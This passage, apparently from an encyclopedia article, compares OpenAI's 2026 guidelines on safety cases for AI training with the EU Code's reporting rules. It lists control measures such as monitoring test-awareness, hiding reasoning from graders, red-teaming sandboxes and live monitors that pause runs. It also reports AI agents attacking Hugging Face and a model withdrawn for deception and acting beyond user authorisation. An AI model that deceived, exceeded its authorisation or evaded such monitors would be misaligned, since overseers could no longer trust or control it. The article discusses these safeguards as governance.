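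### OpenAI adopts the term for training

In September 2026, OpenAI used the term "safety case", which the drafters had not, in its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines followed a series of security incidents, including a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* dates the guidelines to 29 September and quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

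The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They are far more specific about that stage than the Code is. Among other things, OpenAI recommended that developers:

- clean up training data with AI agents and manual review, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks;
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for this that block progress;
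- prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it;
- use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandboxes meant to contain it;
- keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter;
- monitor agents live, with a system that can pause a run before it causes harm.

The Code lists data filtering and ways of making a model's reasoning transparent only as examples of safety mitigations, and it has no rule about what graders may see. The larger difference is that, although Measure 4.2 also applies during training, the provider doesn't have to defend its judgement of the risks in a Model Report until it is about to release the model. A safety case for training has to exist while the model is still in the laboratory, which is where Feakins and colleagues think the argument should begin.

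Under the Code, the AI Office would receive arguments for models that companies considered safe enough to release, but might learn little from Model Reports about the ones they rejected. For example, thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. A company could still go on training from the same base model after rejecting a release, as OpenAI hoped to do.

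thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, was unsure whether OpenAI's proposals would be enough but thought they would be a huge improvement if the company fully implemented them. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, not just an aspiration. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

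This is closer to the first draft of the Code, with its reports at each decision point, than to the final text, but the readers are different. OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review or oversee its decisions. The Chairs' report would have gone to the AI Office, and under METR's template a third party would approve the safety case.
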